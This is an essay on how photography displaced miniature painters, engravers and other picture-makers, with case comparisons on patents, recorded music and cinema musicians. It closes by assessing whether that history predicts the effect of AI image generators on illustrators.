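Prestige also supported painters whose work looked most like photographs. In 1849 the painter Auguste Galimard, whom Benjamin quotes, praised a picture by Ernest Meissonier as at least as accurate as a daguerreotype. In 1890 Meissonier's small painting of Napoleon on campaign in 1814 sold for 850,000 francs, when photographers were selling accurate pictures for a few francs. But no photographer had been there in 1814, so the buyer could not have bought a photograph of that scene.

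Prestige seems to have protected expensive pictures whose buyers wanted to own or display art, but it did much less for painters whose customers mainly wanted a record of a face.

### Photography and modern painting

Photography could have changed painters' style even if no painter lost a sale to it. In the essay *Can Computers Create Art?*, Hertzmann (2018) uses photography as a precedent for artificial intelligence and thinks it likely that photography was "one of the major catalysts of the Modern Art movement".

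According to this argument, the skill of painting realistically was inseparable from the rest of a painter's art before 1839. Cameras then became cheaper and easier to use, and by the end of the century realistic pictures were commonplace. Painters had to ask what was left for them to do, and they turned to mood, colour, feeling and eventually abstraction, which cameras could not provide.

Benjamin had similarly thought that painters began to stress colour because photographs lacked it. He considered Gustave Courbet the last painter who could try to outdo the camera, and thought the Impressionists evaded it. Ibarlucía (2025) reports in *The Crisis of Painting* that the French poet Louis Aragon was harsher at a 1936 debate in Paris. Aragon said painters had met photography with contempt, then imitation, then panic, and had drifted into abstraction until nothing human remained in their work.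 Hertzmann thinks the same change gave painting decades of vitality.

Hertzmann quotes several painters who defined their work against photography. James McNeill Whistler wrote in 1878 that if painting were only copying, "the king of artists would be the photographer". Edvard Munch said he did not fear photography as long as nobody could use it in heaven and hell. Vincent van Gogh told his brother in about 1888 that a mirror image fixed with all its colours would not be a picture, any more than a photograph was.

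These remarks show that painters had photography in mind, but not that it had changed how they painted. A painter who already disliked exact copying would naturally pick the photograph as an example of it. Whistler's argument was older than the daguerreotype, and earlier critics had used other examples. As Pinson shows, the future politician Adolphe Thiers struggled to distinguish truthful imitation from mere illusion in his review of the Salon of 1824. Another critic of the period blamed the death of history painting on the taste for camera obscura effects. When the architect Eugène Viollet-le-Duc heard in 1836 that Daguerre could fix the camera's image, he replied that the result would still be inferior to art because it lacked the artist's touch.

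The dates fit poorly with the idea that photography pushed painters away from realism. In Britain, painting at first became more exact after photography was made public in 1839. John Everett Millais painted every weed on the riverbank in *Ophelia* in 1851 and 1852, and Conway Morris credits the camera with laying the foundations for this near-photographic precision. Baudelaire also complained in 1859 that painters were becoming more literal. J. M. W. Turner, by contrast, had been blurring ships and buildings into light since before photography was public.

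The Impressionists held their first group exhibition in 1874, thirty-five years after Daguerre's announcement, and Cubism followed in about 1907. Hertzmann can reply that painters felt the pressure only once photographs were everywhere, and the first Kodak did go on sale in 1888, the year Van Gogh moved to Arles. But a theory that allows a delay of thirty-five to seventy years fits almost any change in painting, so the dates give it little support.

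Other developments also changed painting in the same decades. Paint in metal tubes, patented in 1841, made it easier to work outdoors, and railways took painters to the coast and countryside. Chemists supplied brighter pigments. Japanese prints, which Monet and Van Gogh collected, gave painters examples of flat colour and abrupt cropping. Private dealers let painters sell pictures that the Salon jury had rejected.

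Sculptors, composers and poets also broke with older conventions between about 1890 and 1914, though the camera had not taken over their work. If all the arts changed together, a cause that affected only pictures cannot explain the whole change in painting.

Many painters used photographs, which counts against the idea that they were fleeing from photography. The Scottish painter David Octavius Hill based his huge group picture of ministers leaving the Church of Scotland in 1843 on portraits that he and Robert Adamson had photographed. Adamson's studio made more than 2,000 images for it, and the painting took 23 years. Degas bought an early Kodak. Monet owned at least four cameras and told a friend that whether he painted from nature was "nobody's business". Whistler etched a demolished Chelsea tavern from an old photograph in 1878, the same year he mocked painters who merely copied.

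Photographers also copied painters. Benjamin describes studios that posed models as Leonardo painting the *Mona Lisa*. Peter Henry Emerson, an English photographer, at first disliked Whistler's misty views of the Thames but later made misty photographs himself. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of who influenced whom. Conway Morris notes that a 1909 colour photograph by John Cimon Warburg closely matches a garden scene Sargent painted more than twenty years earlier, but acknowledges that this may be a coincidence.

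None of this refutes the modest form of Hertzmann's claim. A painter could take a cropped composition from a photograph and still decide that fine detail was no longer worth the labour, and Degas seems to have done something like that. Photography probably made exactness less impressive and gave painters new ways to arrange a picture, but the evidence does not show that painting would have stayed realistic without it.

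### How photography gained standing

Melara argues in *Photography and Other Menaces to Nineteenth-Century French Literary and Artistic Traditions* that photography's popularity forced critics and artists to defend a definition of art that either excluded photographs or included them. French judges soon had to do the same.

A French law of 1793, which predated photography, gave writers, composers, painters and draughtsmen rights over copies of their work. The Paris studio Mayer and Pierson sued rivals who were selling altered copies of its portraits of Lord Palmerston, the British prime minister, and Count Cavour, the Italian statesman. The studio lost in January 1862, when the court treated photography as a mechanical process rather than an art. The appeal court reversed the decision in April, holding that a photograph could qualify for protection if it showed the thought, taste and intelligence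 of its maker.

France's highest court upheld the appeal ruling in November but left judges to decide in each case whether a photograph was artistic enough. Ingres and other well-known artists signed a protest against equating photography with art. Britain avoided the argument because an Act of 1862 listed photographs alongside paintings and drawings as works with copyright.

Some photographers wanted admiration as well as legal rights. In 1853 the miniaturist Sir William Newton advised members of the Photographic Society in London to put their pictures slightly out of focus for artistic effect. Julia Margaret Cameron became famous for soft-focus portraits, and the South Kensington Museum bought dozens of her prints in 1865.

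Pictorialism, an international movement that flourished from about 1885 to 1915, turned such efforts into a campaign. Its members held that a photograph could express feeling as a painting does, and many altered their pictures by hand to prove it. To make a gum print, the photographer coated paper with pigment, gum arabic and a chemical that made the gum harden in light. The photographer then exposed the sheet under a negative and washed away the gum that was still soft, and could brush out details or lighten whole areas during the washing. Each print was different, and some looked like charcoal drawings.

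The Kodak gave the pictorialists another motive, because once anyone could take a photograph, serious amateurs needed to distinguish their work from snapshots. They founded exclusive societies, published magazines and held juried exhibitions, much the same institutions that gave painters their standing. In 1910 the American photographer Alfred Stieglitz organised a large exhibition at the Albright Gallery in Buffalo, New York, and the museum bought fifteen of the photographs.

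Hertzmann treats the Buffalo exhibition as the movement's culmination, after which photographers no longer needed to imitate painting. Stieglitz himself soon called for sharp, unaltered photographs. In December 1940, a century after the daguerreotype, the Museum of Modern Art in New York established a department of photography, with the historian Beaumont Newhall as curator. This gave photographs a permanent place in one of the leading museums of modern painting.

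### Recognition and sales

Most of photography's commercial growth came before any of this recognition, so recognition cannot have caused it. London's studios multiplied in the 1850s, and the craze for cartes de visite began before the French judges ruled in 1862. The one-dollar Brownie went on sale forty years before the Museum of Modern Art set up its photography department.

Copyright could still have affected who received the money. Mayer and Pierson went to court because their portraits of Palmerston and Cavour were worth copying. Copyright let a studio stop rivals from selling its pictures, which probably raised its income and may have made celebrity portraits more expensive for the public.

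Gisèle Freund also thought that photography merchants used the word "art" to attract customers. In a passage of her 1936 thesis that Ibarlucía quotes, she argued that the first photographers had no artistic pretensions, and that merchants claimed to sell art only when the quality of their work was falling. If she was right, photographers did well commercially before they claimed to be artists.

The props in portrait studios give this explanation some support. Photographers posed their customers beside columns and curtains like those in grand painted portraits. An English trade journal, quoted by Benjamin, complained that the column usually stood on a carpet, where nobody would build one. Customers evidently liked to look as though they had sat for a painter. But their taste for this style did not depend on whether judges, critics or museums had accepted photography as art.

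Artistic standing mattered most in a much smaller trade, the sale of photographs to art collectors. Dealers and auction houses built a regular market for them only around 1970. In 2022 a print of *The Flatiron*, a view of a New York skyscraper by the pictorialist Edward Steichen, sold for $11.8 million. The buyer paid for Steichen's name and the print's rarity, much as Sargent's sitters had paid for more than a likeness.

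## Cases that tell the explanations apart

The growth of portrait studios in the 1850s fits both the demand explanation and the superiority explanation, because keen customers and cheaper photographs appeared at about the same time. In six other cases, four from the history of pictures and two from music, the explanations predict different outcomes to some extent, so they are easier to tell apart.

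### Patents in England, France and the United States

Daguerre patented his process in England and Wales on 14 August 1839, five days before Arago disclosed it in Paris. Until the patent expired in August 1853, English photographers needed a licence, while French and American photographers could use the process for free. *Patent Buyouts* (Kremer, 1998) uses France's purchase of the process as a model for modern governments. A government would hold an auction to find out what a patent was worth to its owner, then pay that price plus a markup for the invention's wider benefits. Most of the patents would then be free for anyone to use.

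If technical superiority was enough, the daguerreotype should have spread at roughly the same rate wherever it was free of patents. If demand mattered more, the trade could differ greatly between two such places, and customers should have appeared quickly once the English restrictions ended. The standing explanation predicts that patents made little difference and that photographers did best in Paris, where officials and artists honoured the invention.

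The English licences were expensive. According to Spartacus Educational, William Constable paid Richard Beard £1,000 for Brighton, and the licence for Liverpool cost £2,500. At a guinea each, Constable had to sell about 950 portraits to earn back the fee, not counting the cost of plates, rent or assistants. Alfred Barber agreed to pay £1,220 for Nottingham, in quarterly instalments of £240. He took 53 portraits in four months, which would have brought in about £56 at a guinea each. He fell behind on the instalments, and Beard went to court to close the studio.

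Beard's own London studios charged one guinea for a head-and-shoulders portrait and two guineas for a full-length one in 1842, according to Luminous-Lint. In the United States, the most common daguerreotype size cost about $2, or 8 shillings.

The number of photographers differed much more than the prices did.

| Place and year | Daguerreotype process | Count | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
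| Great Britain, 1851 | Licensed in England and Wales | 51 photographers | 2 |
| United States, 1850 | Free | 938 daguerreotypists | 40 |
| London, about 1851 | Licensed | Fewer than 20 studios | Under 9 |
| Paris, 1848 | Free | 13 studios | About 13 |
| New York City, 1850 | Free | More than 70 studios | More than 135 |

The British census figure is probably too low. Constable described himself in 1851 as a "Flour Manufacturer and Heliographic Artist", and a clerk could easily have counted him as a miller. *Making a Case*, Edwards's study of daguerreotype cases, mentions hundreds of studios working under Beard's patent, although some lasted only a few years. But even if the census missed four out of five photographers, Britain would have had about 12 per million people, less than a third of the American rate.

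Britain also produced far fewer daguerreotypes than the United States. A state survey counted 403,626 made in Massachusetts in the year to June 1855, more than one for every three inhabitants. Edwards estimates that tens of thousands were made in Britain over the life of the process. That seems low, because the Liverpool studio alone would have made 3,000 a year at its opening rate, but even a total several times higher would be small by American standards.

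England then caught up, and by 1861 it had about as many photographers per head as the United States. This fits the other evidence of latent demand, although collodion arrived in the same years and must have helped. Photographers were at first unsure whether they could use collodion freely, because Talbot claimed his patent covered it. In May 1854 he obtained an injunction against the photographer James Henderson, but that December a jury rejected the claim in a case against another photographer, Martin Laroche.

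Prices also began to fall before the daguerreotype patent expired. In July 1852 a Parisian, Joseph Meurant, opened a studio in Brighton and offered portraits from 5 shillings. Constable had charged 12s 6d nine years earlier. Beard had spent heavily on lawsuits and went bankrupt in 1850, according to the National Portrait Gallery's *Richard Beard*, and Pritchard notes that he could then no longer defend his patents in court. The English monopoly therefore weakened over several years, which makes its effect harder to date.

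Scotland is an imperfect comparison. Daguerre's patent did not apply there, but Beard patented his improvements to the process in Scotland, so Scottish photographers were not entirely free of patent restrictions either.

The comparison between Paris and New York is more useful, because photographers in both cities could use the daguerreotype without paying for a licence. McCauley's *Industrial madness* counts thirteen commercial studios in Paris in 1848, nine years after the French state gave the process away. Two years later, New York had at least ten times as many studios for its size. French prices also stayed fairly high. Photographers in Marseille charged 15 francs in the 1850s, or about 12 shillings, which was nearly what Constable had charged in Brighton under Beard's licence.

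Better technology cannot explain this difference, since both places used the same technology. Americans may have wanted portraits more because so many families had moved west or emigrated from Europe. They also had fewer skilled miniaturists and printmakers to choose from, and their "picture factories" cut costs by dividing the work. The revolution of 1848 must have closed some Paris studios, and the counts for the two cities come from different kinds of record, but neither is likely to explain a tenfold gap.

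The number of photography studios in Paris grew to almost 400 by 1871, but mostly after the cheaper collodion process and the carte de visite appeared, so official honours did not help much.

### The calotype and the daguerreotype

Talbot patented the calotype in February 1841, a month before Beard opened his London daguerreotype studio, so the two processes entered the English portrait trade at almost the same time. Both required a licence. The calotype could be copied and was easier to work with, but the daguerreotype was much sharper.

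The superiority explanation predicts a winner only if we first decide whether copies or detail mattered more. Under the demand explanation, customers wanted an exact record of a face, so they should have chosen the daguerreotype and done without copies. Under the standing explanation, the calotype should have had the advantage, because critics and educated amateurs thought it more artistic.

The daguerreotype was far more successful than the calotype. Henry Collen and Antoine Claudet both took licences to make calotype portraits in London, and Pritchard reports that by 1845 both had concluded they were losing money on them. Talbot sold few other licences to portrait studios. About 500 people are known to have made calotypes between 1841 and 1860, many of them amateurs.

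Prices do not seem to explain this. In the summer of 1854, Grey and Hall's studio in Brighton charged 15 shillings for a large calotype in a gilt frame, while its daguerreotypes started at 6 shillings. The two products differed in size and framing, so calotypes of the same size might have cost no more. Talbot's licences also cost less upfront than Beard's. In 1852 Talbot usually asked professionals for £100 to £150 a year, while Constable had paid Beard £1,000 at the start.

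Some customers did choose the softer calotype, but too few to support a national trade. In 1854, Hennah and Kent's calotype gallery in Brighton photographed the Duke of Devonshire, Countess Granville and other titled visitors. These sitters could afford painted portraits, and some may have liked the calotype because it looked more like a drawing.

Studios' use of collodion is even better evidence that early customers cared little about copies. The process could supply any number of sharp prints, but many studios of the 1850s used it to make single pictures. The photographer underexposed the glass negative and put black paper, varnish or velvet behind it, which made the image look positive. The customer took the negative home in a case like a daguerreotype's, so the studio had nothing left to print from.

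According to Spartacus Educational, most customers wanted a cheap alternative to the daguerreotype. William Lane, a Brighton frame-maker turned photographer, sold one made on glass, which he called a "verreotype". In an advertisement of January 1856, he said that verreotypes had no metallic glare, took little time and could be made in rain, when a daguerreotypist could not work. A customer could see the picture almost at once, and it cost less to make than a paper print because it needed no printing.

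Customers began to want copies in large numbers only with the carte de visite craze, nearly a decade after collodion had made sharp copies possible. The demand for a dozen copies was therefore probably largely new, though people had likely wanted single likenesses for much longer.

### Gallows for engravers

On 8 December 1839 the Paris magazine *La Caricature* published Théodore Maurisset's lithograph *La Daguerreotypomanie*, which shows crowds queuing for portraits while dealers sell cameras and lessons. One corner has a row of gallows, advertised for hire to engravers, some of whom have already hanged themselves. The joke depended on readers finding photography's threat to engravers plausible.

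Photography was of little use to most of the engravers' customers, because a publisher needed thousands of identical pictures in ink and nobody could yet print a good photograph on a press. The superiority explanation predicts that engravers would keep their work until somebody solved this problem, then lose it quickly. The demand explanation predicts much the same, since readers wanted cheap pictures of people and events and would take them from whoever could supply them. The standing explanation predicts that line engraving on metal would last longest, because it was the most admired kind of engraving.

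Inventors tried to print photographs in ink from the start. In Vienna, Joseph Berres covered parts of a daguerreotype with varnish, etched the rest with nitric acid, and inked the plate. The two known copies of his pamphlet contain different pictures, so Rooseboom thinks Berres could not get enough impressions from one plate to illustrate all 200 copies. Later methods produced more impressions, but these lacked deep blacks and had too few shades of grey. Publishers could paste real photographs into books, but that was slow and the prints tended to fade.

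Printmakers also had the advantage of being able to depict an event before it happened. On 7 April 1852, the Amsterdam lithographer Theodoor Brüggemann registered a print of the unveiling of Rembrandt's statue, seven weeks before it took place.

Engravers and lithographers also gained work from photography. The Dutch publisher Suringar wanted a photographic likeness of the poet Hendrik Tollens for a book, so he had a daguerreotype taken. He could not print it, so he paid an engraver to copy it onto steel. The Rijksmuseum has about 200 portrait lithographs by J. P. Berghaus, who drew slightly more than a third of them from photographs. Copyists could also correct flaws in a photograph. A photograph of the theologian J. J. Prins shows him squinting in the bright light needed for the exposure, but in the lithograph his eyes are open.

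The print trade was booming in London and Paris in these decades. According to *Graphic versus Photographic in the Nineteenth-Century Reproduction* (Fawcett, 1986), the dealer Ernest Gambart imported £20,000 worth of prints into Britain in 1845. In 1847, dealers founded a Printsellers' Association to regulate prices and stamp genuine proofs. Photographs could not yet compete with prints as copies of paintings, because photographic chemicals responded to less than half the colour spectrum and turned some bright colours nearly black.

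The Dutch evidence is similar but less exact. The Amsterdam chamber of commerce reported in 1867 that the city's printers and lithographers were doing well and employed many people. Its report relied on the firms' own accounts and contained no figures. The earliest serious complaint Rooseboom found that photography was hurting engravers dates from August 1869, when an Amsterdam newspaper wrote that entering the trade took courage.

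British census figures are less favourable for engravers. The 1841 census counted 5,221 engravers in Great Britain, about 282 per million people. Ditto Books gives 4,715 for England and Wales in 1861, or 235 per million. If engravers were as common in Scotland as in England and Wales in 1841, their number in England and Wales rose slightly by 1861 but fell by about 17 per cent relative to the population. The number of painters kept pace with population growth over the same period.

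Photography is unlikely to have caused this fall, since photographers could not yet do most of what engravers did, though lithographers could. Printers had also learned to copy a wood block in metal by electrotyping, so one engraver's work could supply any number of impressions. Some of the fall may come from how clerks sorted occupations, because the 1861 list has a separate heading for 631 people who enamelled, stained or engraved glass.

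Prestige did not save line engraving in Britain. Fawcett writes that it was becoming less profitable by the 1830s, before photography. A group of leading engravers spent nearly two decades, at their own expense, on a series after pictures in the National Gallery. By 1845 they had finished only 29 plates, and the series was sold off cheaply. Meanwhile wood engraving, which was less prestigious, flourished because printers could lock the block into the same frame as the type and print words and pictures together. The *Art Journal*, which supported line engraving, published 37 steel engravings and more than 800 wood engravings in its 1849 volume. French line engravers did better, and Henriquel-Dupont earned fame and high fees, so prestige did give some protection where the state and rich buyers supported the craft.

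Printers got their first good photographic methods in the 1860s. To make a Woodburytype, a process introduced in 1864, the printer pressed a hardened gelatine relief of the photograph into a lead plate, filled the hollows with pigmented gelatine, and transferred the pigmented gelatine to paper. The prints were beautiful, but printers used such methods mainly for expensive books.

Half-tone printing, which spread in the 1880s, finally brought photographs to the ordinary press. A technician photographed the picture through a glass screen ruled with fine lines, which broke it into dots that were larger in dark areas and smaller in light ones. The dots were then etched in relief on a metal block, which the printer could set alongside type. At normal reading distance, the eye blends the dots into greys. In the early 1890s, an American magazine might pay up to $300 for a full-page wood engraving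 and about $20 for a half-tone.

Half-tones then displaced most of the wood engravers who worked for magazines and newspapers. Some found work touching up half-tone blocks by hand, much as miniaturists had coloured photographs. Maurisset had predicted the engravers' fate correctly, but about fifty years too early. The delay strongly favours the superiority explanation, because readers had wanted cheap pictures all along and the engravers' standing did not change in the 1880s.

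### The miniature revival

Painters founded a society of miniaturists in London in 1896, and American painters founded one three years later, even though photography had kept improving. By 1900 photographers had faster plates, better lenses and cheaper cameras than in 1860, and from 1907 they could buy plates that recorded colour. If photography had ruined the miniature by doing the same job better, these improvements should have brought the miniature closer to extinction than ever. Buyers also had no reason to return to miniatures if they had only ever wanted an exact likeness.

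The critic A. L. Baldry went further and denied that photography had harmed miniature painting at all. In *Modern Miniature Painting* (1908), he wrote that the miniaturist's work was "probably more popular to-day" than ever. He thought that a good miniature had artistic qualities and a purpose that no photograph could share, but conceded that photography might have been a serious rival to the "mechanically exact miniature".

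With this concession, he admits much of what he set out to deny. Most of the miniaturists who lost their customers in the 1840s and 1850s had sold likenesses, and many of them were competent rather than gifted, so if photographers took that part of the trade, they took most of it.

Baldry also thought photography had changed what customers expected. A miniature had once been a piece of jewellery as well as a portrait, so painters had left out unimportant details and treated the sitter as part of a decorative design. By 1908, he wrote in *Modern Miniature Painting*, nearly everyone wanted a miniature to be "a portrait pure and simple", and many customers were just as happy with a coloured photograph. This is hard to reconcile with his opinion that good miniaturists had nothing to fear from the camera.

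He gave no sales, prices or numbers of painters, so his claim about popularity is only the impression of a critic who admired the art. It is very unlikely to be true of the whole trade. The Royal Academy showed 33 miniatures in 1870. If the revival had tripled that number, miniaturists would have been right to feel that their art was thriving, but they would still have shown only a third as many as in 1830.

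The revival supports the standing explanation, but only for a small, expensive market. By then, photographs were so common that a hand-painted portrait had become unusual, and some wealthy people wanted one for that reason. Prestige had not protected the much larger trade of the 1840s and 1850s.

### Cinema musicians

Cinemas usually showed silent films with live music. In the 1920s, a large city cinema had an orchestra, and a small one had a pianist or an organist. In August 1926, Warner Bros. presented *Don Juan*, a film with recorded orchestral music but no recorded speech. One of its selling points was that a small-town cinema could offer the music of a big-city orchestra. *The Jazz Singer*, with some recorded singing and talking, followed in October 1927.

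Audiences wanted music with their films both before and after films had recorded sound, so a change in demand for music cannot explain what happened to cinema musicians. The superiority explanation predicts that cinema owners would dismiss the musicians once recordings were good enough and cheaper, while the standing explanation predicts that people would value a live orchestra as art and pay to keep it.

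The American Federation of Musicians, a union, reported that 22,000 cinema musicians had lost their jobs by 1930. Hollywood studios hired a few hundred musicians to record soundtracks, only one or two for every hundred who had lost their jobs. In Britain, cinemas provided roughly three-quarters of paid work for musicians in the late 1920s. Membership of the Musicians' Union fell from about 20,000 in 1928 to about 7,000 by the end of the 1930s.

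The unions wanted public sympathy, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Membership also fell because unemployed players stopped paying their subscriptions, and many musicians lost jobs in hotels and theatres because of the Depression. But the first dismissals began before the crash of October 1929, so the Depression cannot explain them. American cinema owners dismissed their orchestras while weekly attendance was rising, from about 57 million in 1927 to about 90 million in 1930, by the usual estimate.

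The American union argued its case on artistic grounds. In 1929 and 1930 it ran newspaper advertisements that mocked "canned music" and showed a robot replacing human players. Many people signed cards supporting the campaign but kept buying tickets for sound films.

Audiences' sympathy had little effect, partly because audiences did not hire the musicians. In the simple model of buyers choosing between miniatures and photographs, the person who pays for a picture also enjoys it, but in a cinema the owner paid the orchestra and the audience listened to it. Someone who slightly preferred live music could not buy it separately, and could only show that preference by staying away from the film. If only a few people did so, the owner still saved a whole orchestra's wages. Cost therefore decided the outcome even more completely than in the portrait trade, and within about three years rather than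 thirty.

### Recorded music and live performance

Sound film used recordings to replace musicians who were already playing for a paying audience. But most people who bought records for the home would not otherwise have hired a musician, so records should have expanded the market for music more than they reduced the number of musicians.

The United States census counted 92,174 musicians and music teachers in 1900, when few homes had a phonograph, and 130,265 in 1920, when Americans were buying about $100 million worth of records a year. Relative to population, that is a rise from about 1,210 per million people to about 1,230. The figure was higher in 1910, at about 1,510, so records may have taken some work from musicians and teachers in the second decade, perhaps by giving families a reason not to pay for piano lessons.

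The effect of records is hard to isolate in these totals. Cinemas were hiring thousands of players in the same years, which could have made up for losses elsewhere. The census also counted music teachers with performers, and it recorded people's usual occupation even if they were out of work. The 1930 census lists 165,128 musicians and music teachers, more than any earlier census, although many cinema players had just lost their jobs.

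Recordings replaced performers where people had paid for live music mainly as background or for dancing. By the 1930s a bar could install a jukebox instead of hiring a band. In August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records, and its dispute with the two largest record companies lasted until late 1944. The companies agreed to pay royalties into a fund that hired musicians for free public concerts. They probably would not have agreed if they could have made records without the union's members, so the musicians had some bargaining power that the engravers lacked.

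Live performance survived as an occupation. In *Rockonomics* (2019), the economist Alan Krueger counts about 214,000 musicians and singers in the United States in 2016. They made up about 0.13 per cent of the workforce, a share that had hardly changed since 1970, although recordings had become far cheaper and easier to get.

Concertgoers pay for things that a recording does not provide, such as the performer's presence, the crowd and the occasion. Some of the appeal is prestige, but much of it is that concerts serve a different purpose from recordings. Records can also increase demand for concerts, because people want to see singers whose songs they know. The demand explanation fits this case best, with prestige as a smaller factor, but we cannot tell from employment totals how many performances people would have paid for without the phonograph.

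### Riepl's law

In 1913 Wolfgang Riepl, a newspaper editor in Nuremberg, published a study of how news travelled in the ancient world. He observed that more advanced methods of communication never completely and permanently displaced simpler ones that people had adopted and found useful. People kept using the simpler methods, but for other tasks. German writers on the media later called this Riepl's law, and people often shorten it to the claim that new media do not eliminate old ones.

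Most of the cases fit the law if a few surviving users are enough. Artists still make wood engravings, painters still paint miniatures, orchestras sometimes accompany silent films, and a few photographers make daguerreotypes. The physionotrace, a machine for drawing profiles, is closer to a true exception because nobody seems to have built a lasting trade on it again.

But Riepl's law is very hard to disprove, because it counts a handful of enthusiasts as survival. It also doesn't predict employment. The law would still hold if 21,900 of the 22,000 American cinema musicians had lost their jobs and the other hundred had kept playing. Riepl was writing about methods of sending news, and did not claim that the people who used them would keep their livelihoods.

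His remark about finding other tasks is more useful than the law itself. Wood engravers who stayed in work after half-tone printing arrived mostly sold prints as art instead of illustrating the news, and the revived miniature was a luxury, no longer the usual way to remember an absent relative. Far fewer people made a living from each new task than from the old one. Live music is different because concerts, dances and weddings already employed many musicians before recording existed.

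### The cases compared

| Case | What happened | Explanation it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daguerreotype patents | England lagged behind the United States, then caught up; New York had far more studios per head than Paris, though the process was free in both | Demand, once prices were low enough | Moderate: the gaps are large, but the counts come from different kinds of record |
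| Calotype and daguerreotype | Portrait customers chose the sharper picture over the one that could be copied | Demand for an exact likeness | Strong for the outcome, weaker for customers' reasons |
| Engraving | Engravers kept most of their work until half-tone printing in the 1880s | Superiority | Strong on timing, weak on the number of jobs lost |
| Miniature revival | A small luxury trade recovered although photographs had improved | Standing | Weak: no sales figures |
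| Cinema musicians | Owners replaced most players within a few years while audiences grew | Superiority, mainly lower cost | Strong on direction, though the job figures come from unions |
| Recorded and live music | Records sold widely and live performance survived | Demand, with some help from standing | Moderate: the totals mix performers with teachers and hide other changes |

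## The argument from photography to image generators

Photographers took most of the trade in small likenesses from miniaturists, while painting survived as an art. Writers cite the survival of painting to reassure artists about image generators, or the miniaturists' loss of trade to warn them.

### The reassuring argument

The reassuring argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Photographers took over practical picture-making, such as cheap portraits, but painting survived as an art.
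2. Artists adapted, either by taking up the camera or by painting what it could not photograph.
3. Image generators resemble photography in the ways that mattered.
4. Artists will therefore adapt again, and art will survive.

Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist at the software company Adobe, made an early version of this argument in 2018, about four years before image generators became widely used. He wrote that photography had displaced older techniques that served "non-artistic functions", such as the social function of portraits, while giving painting new life. He predicted "the same trajectory" for AI, in which some people would dismiss it as mechanical, a few artists would explore it, and eventually everyone would accept it as a tool. He expected the human tasks that disappeared to be mostly mechanical ones that needed little creativity.

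Hertzmann also used the example of computer animation. Disney's animators feared computers in the 1980s, and the studio did eventually give up hand-drawn films. But animators now work in many more places, including video games and visual effects. He concluded that new technology does not cause net unemployment, because new kinds of work replace the old. This is a claim about the total number of jobs, so it could be true even if many animators never worked again.

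Once text-to-image systems were widely available, Hertzmann (2022) dealt with this problem more directly in *When Machines Change Art*, which distinguished the effects on today's workers from the effects over decades. He accepted that illustrators and concept artists, who draw the first designs for films and games, faced real threats to their livelihoods. In the long run, he thought, traditional roles shrink but the range of roles grows. Photography hurt artists' jobs if "artist" has its 1840 meaning, but not if it has today's broader meaning, which includes photographers and film-makers. Many of the new jobs went to other people, though, so this growth would have been little comfort to a miniaturist of 1840.

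Later versions of the argument are similar. *Art and the science of generative AI* (2023) calls generative AI a new medium and "not the harbinger of art's demise". *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) repeats the comparison with photography and reports experiments in which professional artists' expertise helped them use the new tools. The MIT Press Reader's *The Prompt Engineer Is the Artist of Our Age* puts it most simply, saying painters "weren't replaced; they were liberated". Hertzmann still put photography first when Bauman asked him for the most useful historical comparisons in an April 2026 interview, *Aaron Hertzmann on Caring about People*.

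In *Someday we will all be artists*, the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas gives a different reason for optimism. Imas concedes that many portrait painters lost their livelihoods to photographers, but argues that people who buy art also want a connection with the person who made it. Imas expects that as machines make other goods cheaper, people will have more money to spend on things whose value depends on a human maker, so more people will work as artists, or at least as artisans. Unlike Hertzmann, whose optimism depends mainly on artists learning to use the tools, Imas is relying on buyers to keep preferring human work.

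The first premise may be circular. In 1830 people regarded a good miniature as art. If we call miniatures "practical" only because photographers later took over the trade, the premise is true by definition and can't help us predict which pictures are safe now. Hertzmann's prediction that mostly mechanical tasks will disappear has the same weakness, unless we can say in advance which tasks are mechanical.

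### The pessimistic argument

The pessimistic argument uses the same history:

1. Miniaturists lost most of their trade, although critics admired the best of them.
2. Their customers left because photographs were cheaper, quicker and good enough.
3. Generated pictures are cheaper and quicker than an illustrator's, and good enough for many uses.
4. Illustrators and others who sell pictures for practical uses will therefore lose much of their trade, even if art survives.

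The NESS (2022), an American sceptics' society, made an early version of this argument on its blog, using furniture as well as photography. Machines had made most woodworkers' skills obsolete, and the society expected image generators to do something similar. Some readers objected that a chair isn't art. The reply was that a trade can disappear whether or not its products are art.

In *The Work of Art in an Age of Mechanical Generation*, Frank (2021) wrote that the camera "wiped out" the trade in miniatures. He thought AI might go further and make pictures to a customer's specification without an artist. He still expected art to survive, because people want it to express human life.

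Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, a book on AI in the creative industries, similarly describe the people who feared photography as "locally right and structurally wrong". The miniaturists were right to fear for their own trade, but painting survived. Woodbridge and O'Hare also warn that technology companies have used such history dishonestly, to tell artists that resistance is always a mistake.

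The book identifies a pattern in about twenty technologies introduced between 1839 and 2022. People ridicule the new technology, then panic about it on moral grounds, then fear for their jobs. Unions and lawmakers respond, and the eventual settlement takes one of three forms: the old craft dies, the new technology's owners pay to support it, or the two coexist. Since nearly any outcome would fit one of these three, illustrators cannot use the pattern to predict which to expect.

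Woodbridge and O'Hare argue in their book that unions do better to demand payment than a ban. The fund that American musicians won from record companies in the 1940s still pays for live music, whereas a London branch of the British Musicians' Union voted in 1982 to ban synthesisers and achieved nothing. Two cases are not much evidence, but they show that technology alone did not determine every outcome.

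The pessimistic argument also has a weak point, because people who lose a trade do not always lose their livelihood. Many miniaturists who lost commissions earned a living by colouring photographs or running studios, and the number of British artists kept pace with the population until at least 1861.

The two arguments are compatible, because one is mainly about the future of art and the other about the incomes of particular artists. *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023) similarly separates the fear of job losses in illustration, animation and graphic design from the fear that AI will change art in the traditional sense. But both arguments assume that generators resemble cameras. If the two technologies differ in an important way, photography is weaker evidence for either argument.

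### How far generators resemble cameras

People use cameras and generators in similar ways. *From Creation to Curriculum* (2024) points out that both give quick results, so the user can try something, look at it and try again. Photographers often choose one picture from hundreds, and people using generators may choose from even more. Neither needs to know how to draw. Critics have complained that users of both only push a button.

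These similarities help answer the question of whether a generated picture can be art. They matter less to whether illustrators will lose work, because most clients do not care how many attempts a picture took. The important similarities for illustrators' work are that both technologies made pictures much cheaper and faster to produce, and let people without training make their own. The two technologies also differ in at least four important ways.

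**A photograph records something that was there.** Light from a person's face reaches the plate or sensor and leaves an image. Most image generators work by diffusion, a process explained in *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, 2024). During training, the developers add random noise to pictures, and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. The finished picture can show a person who doesn't exist.

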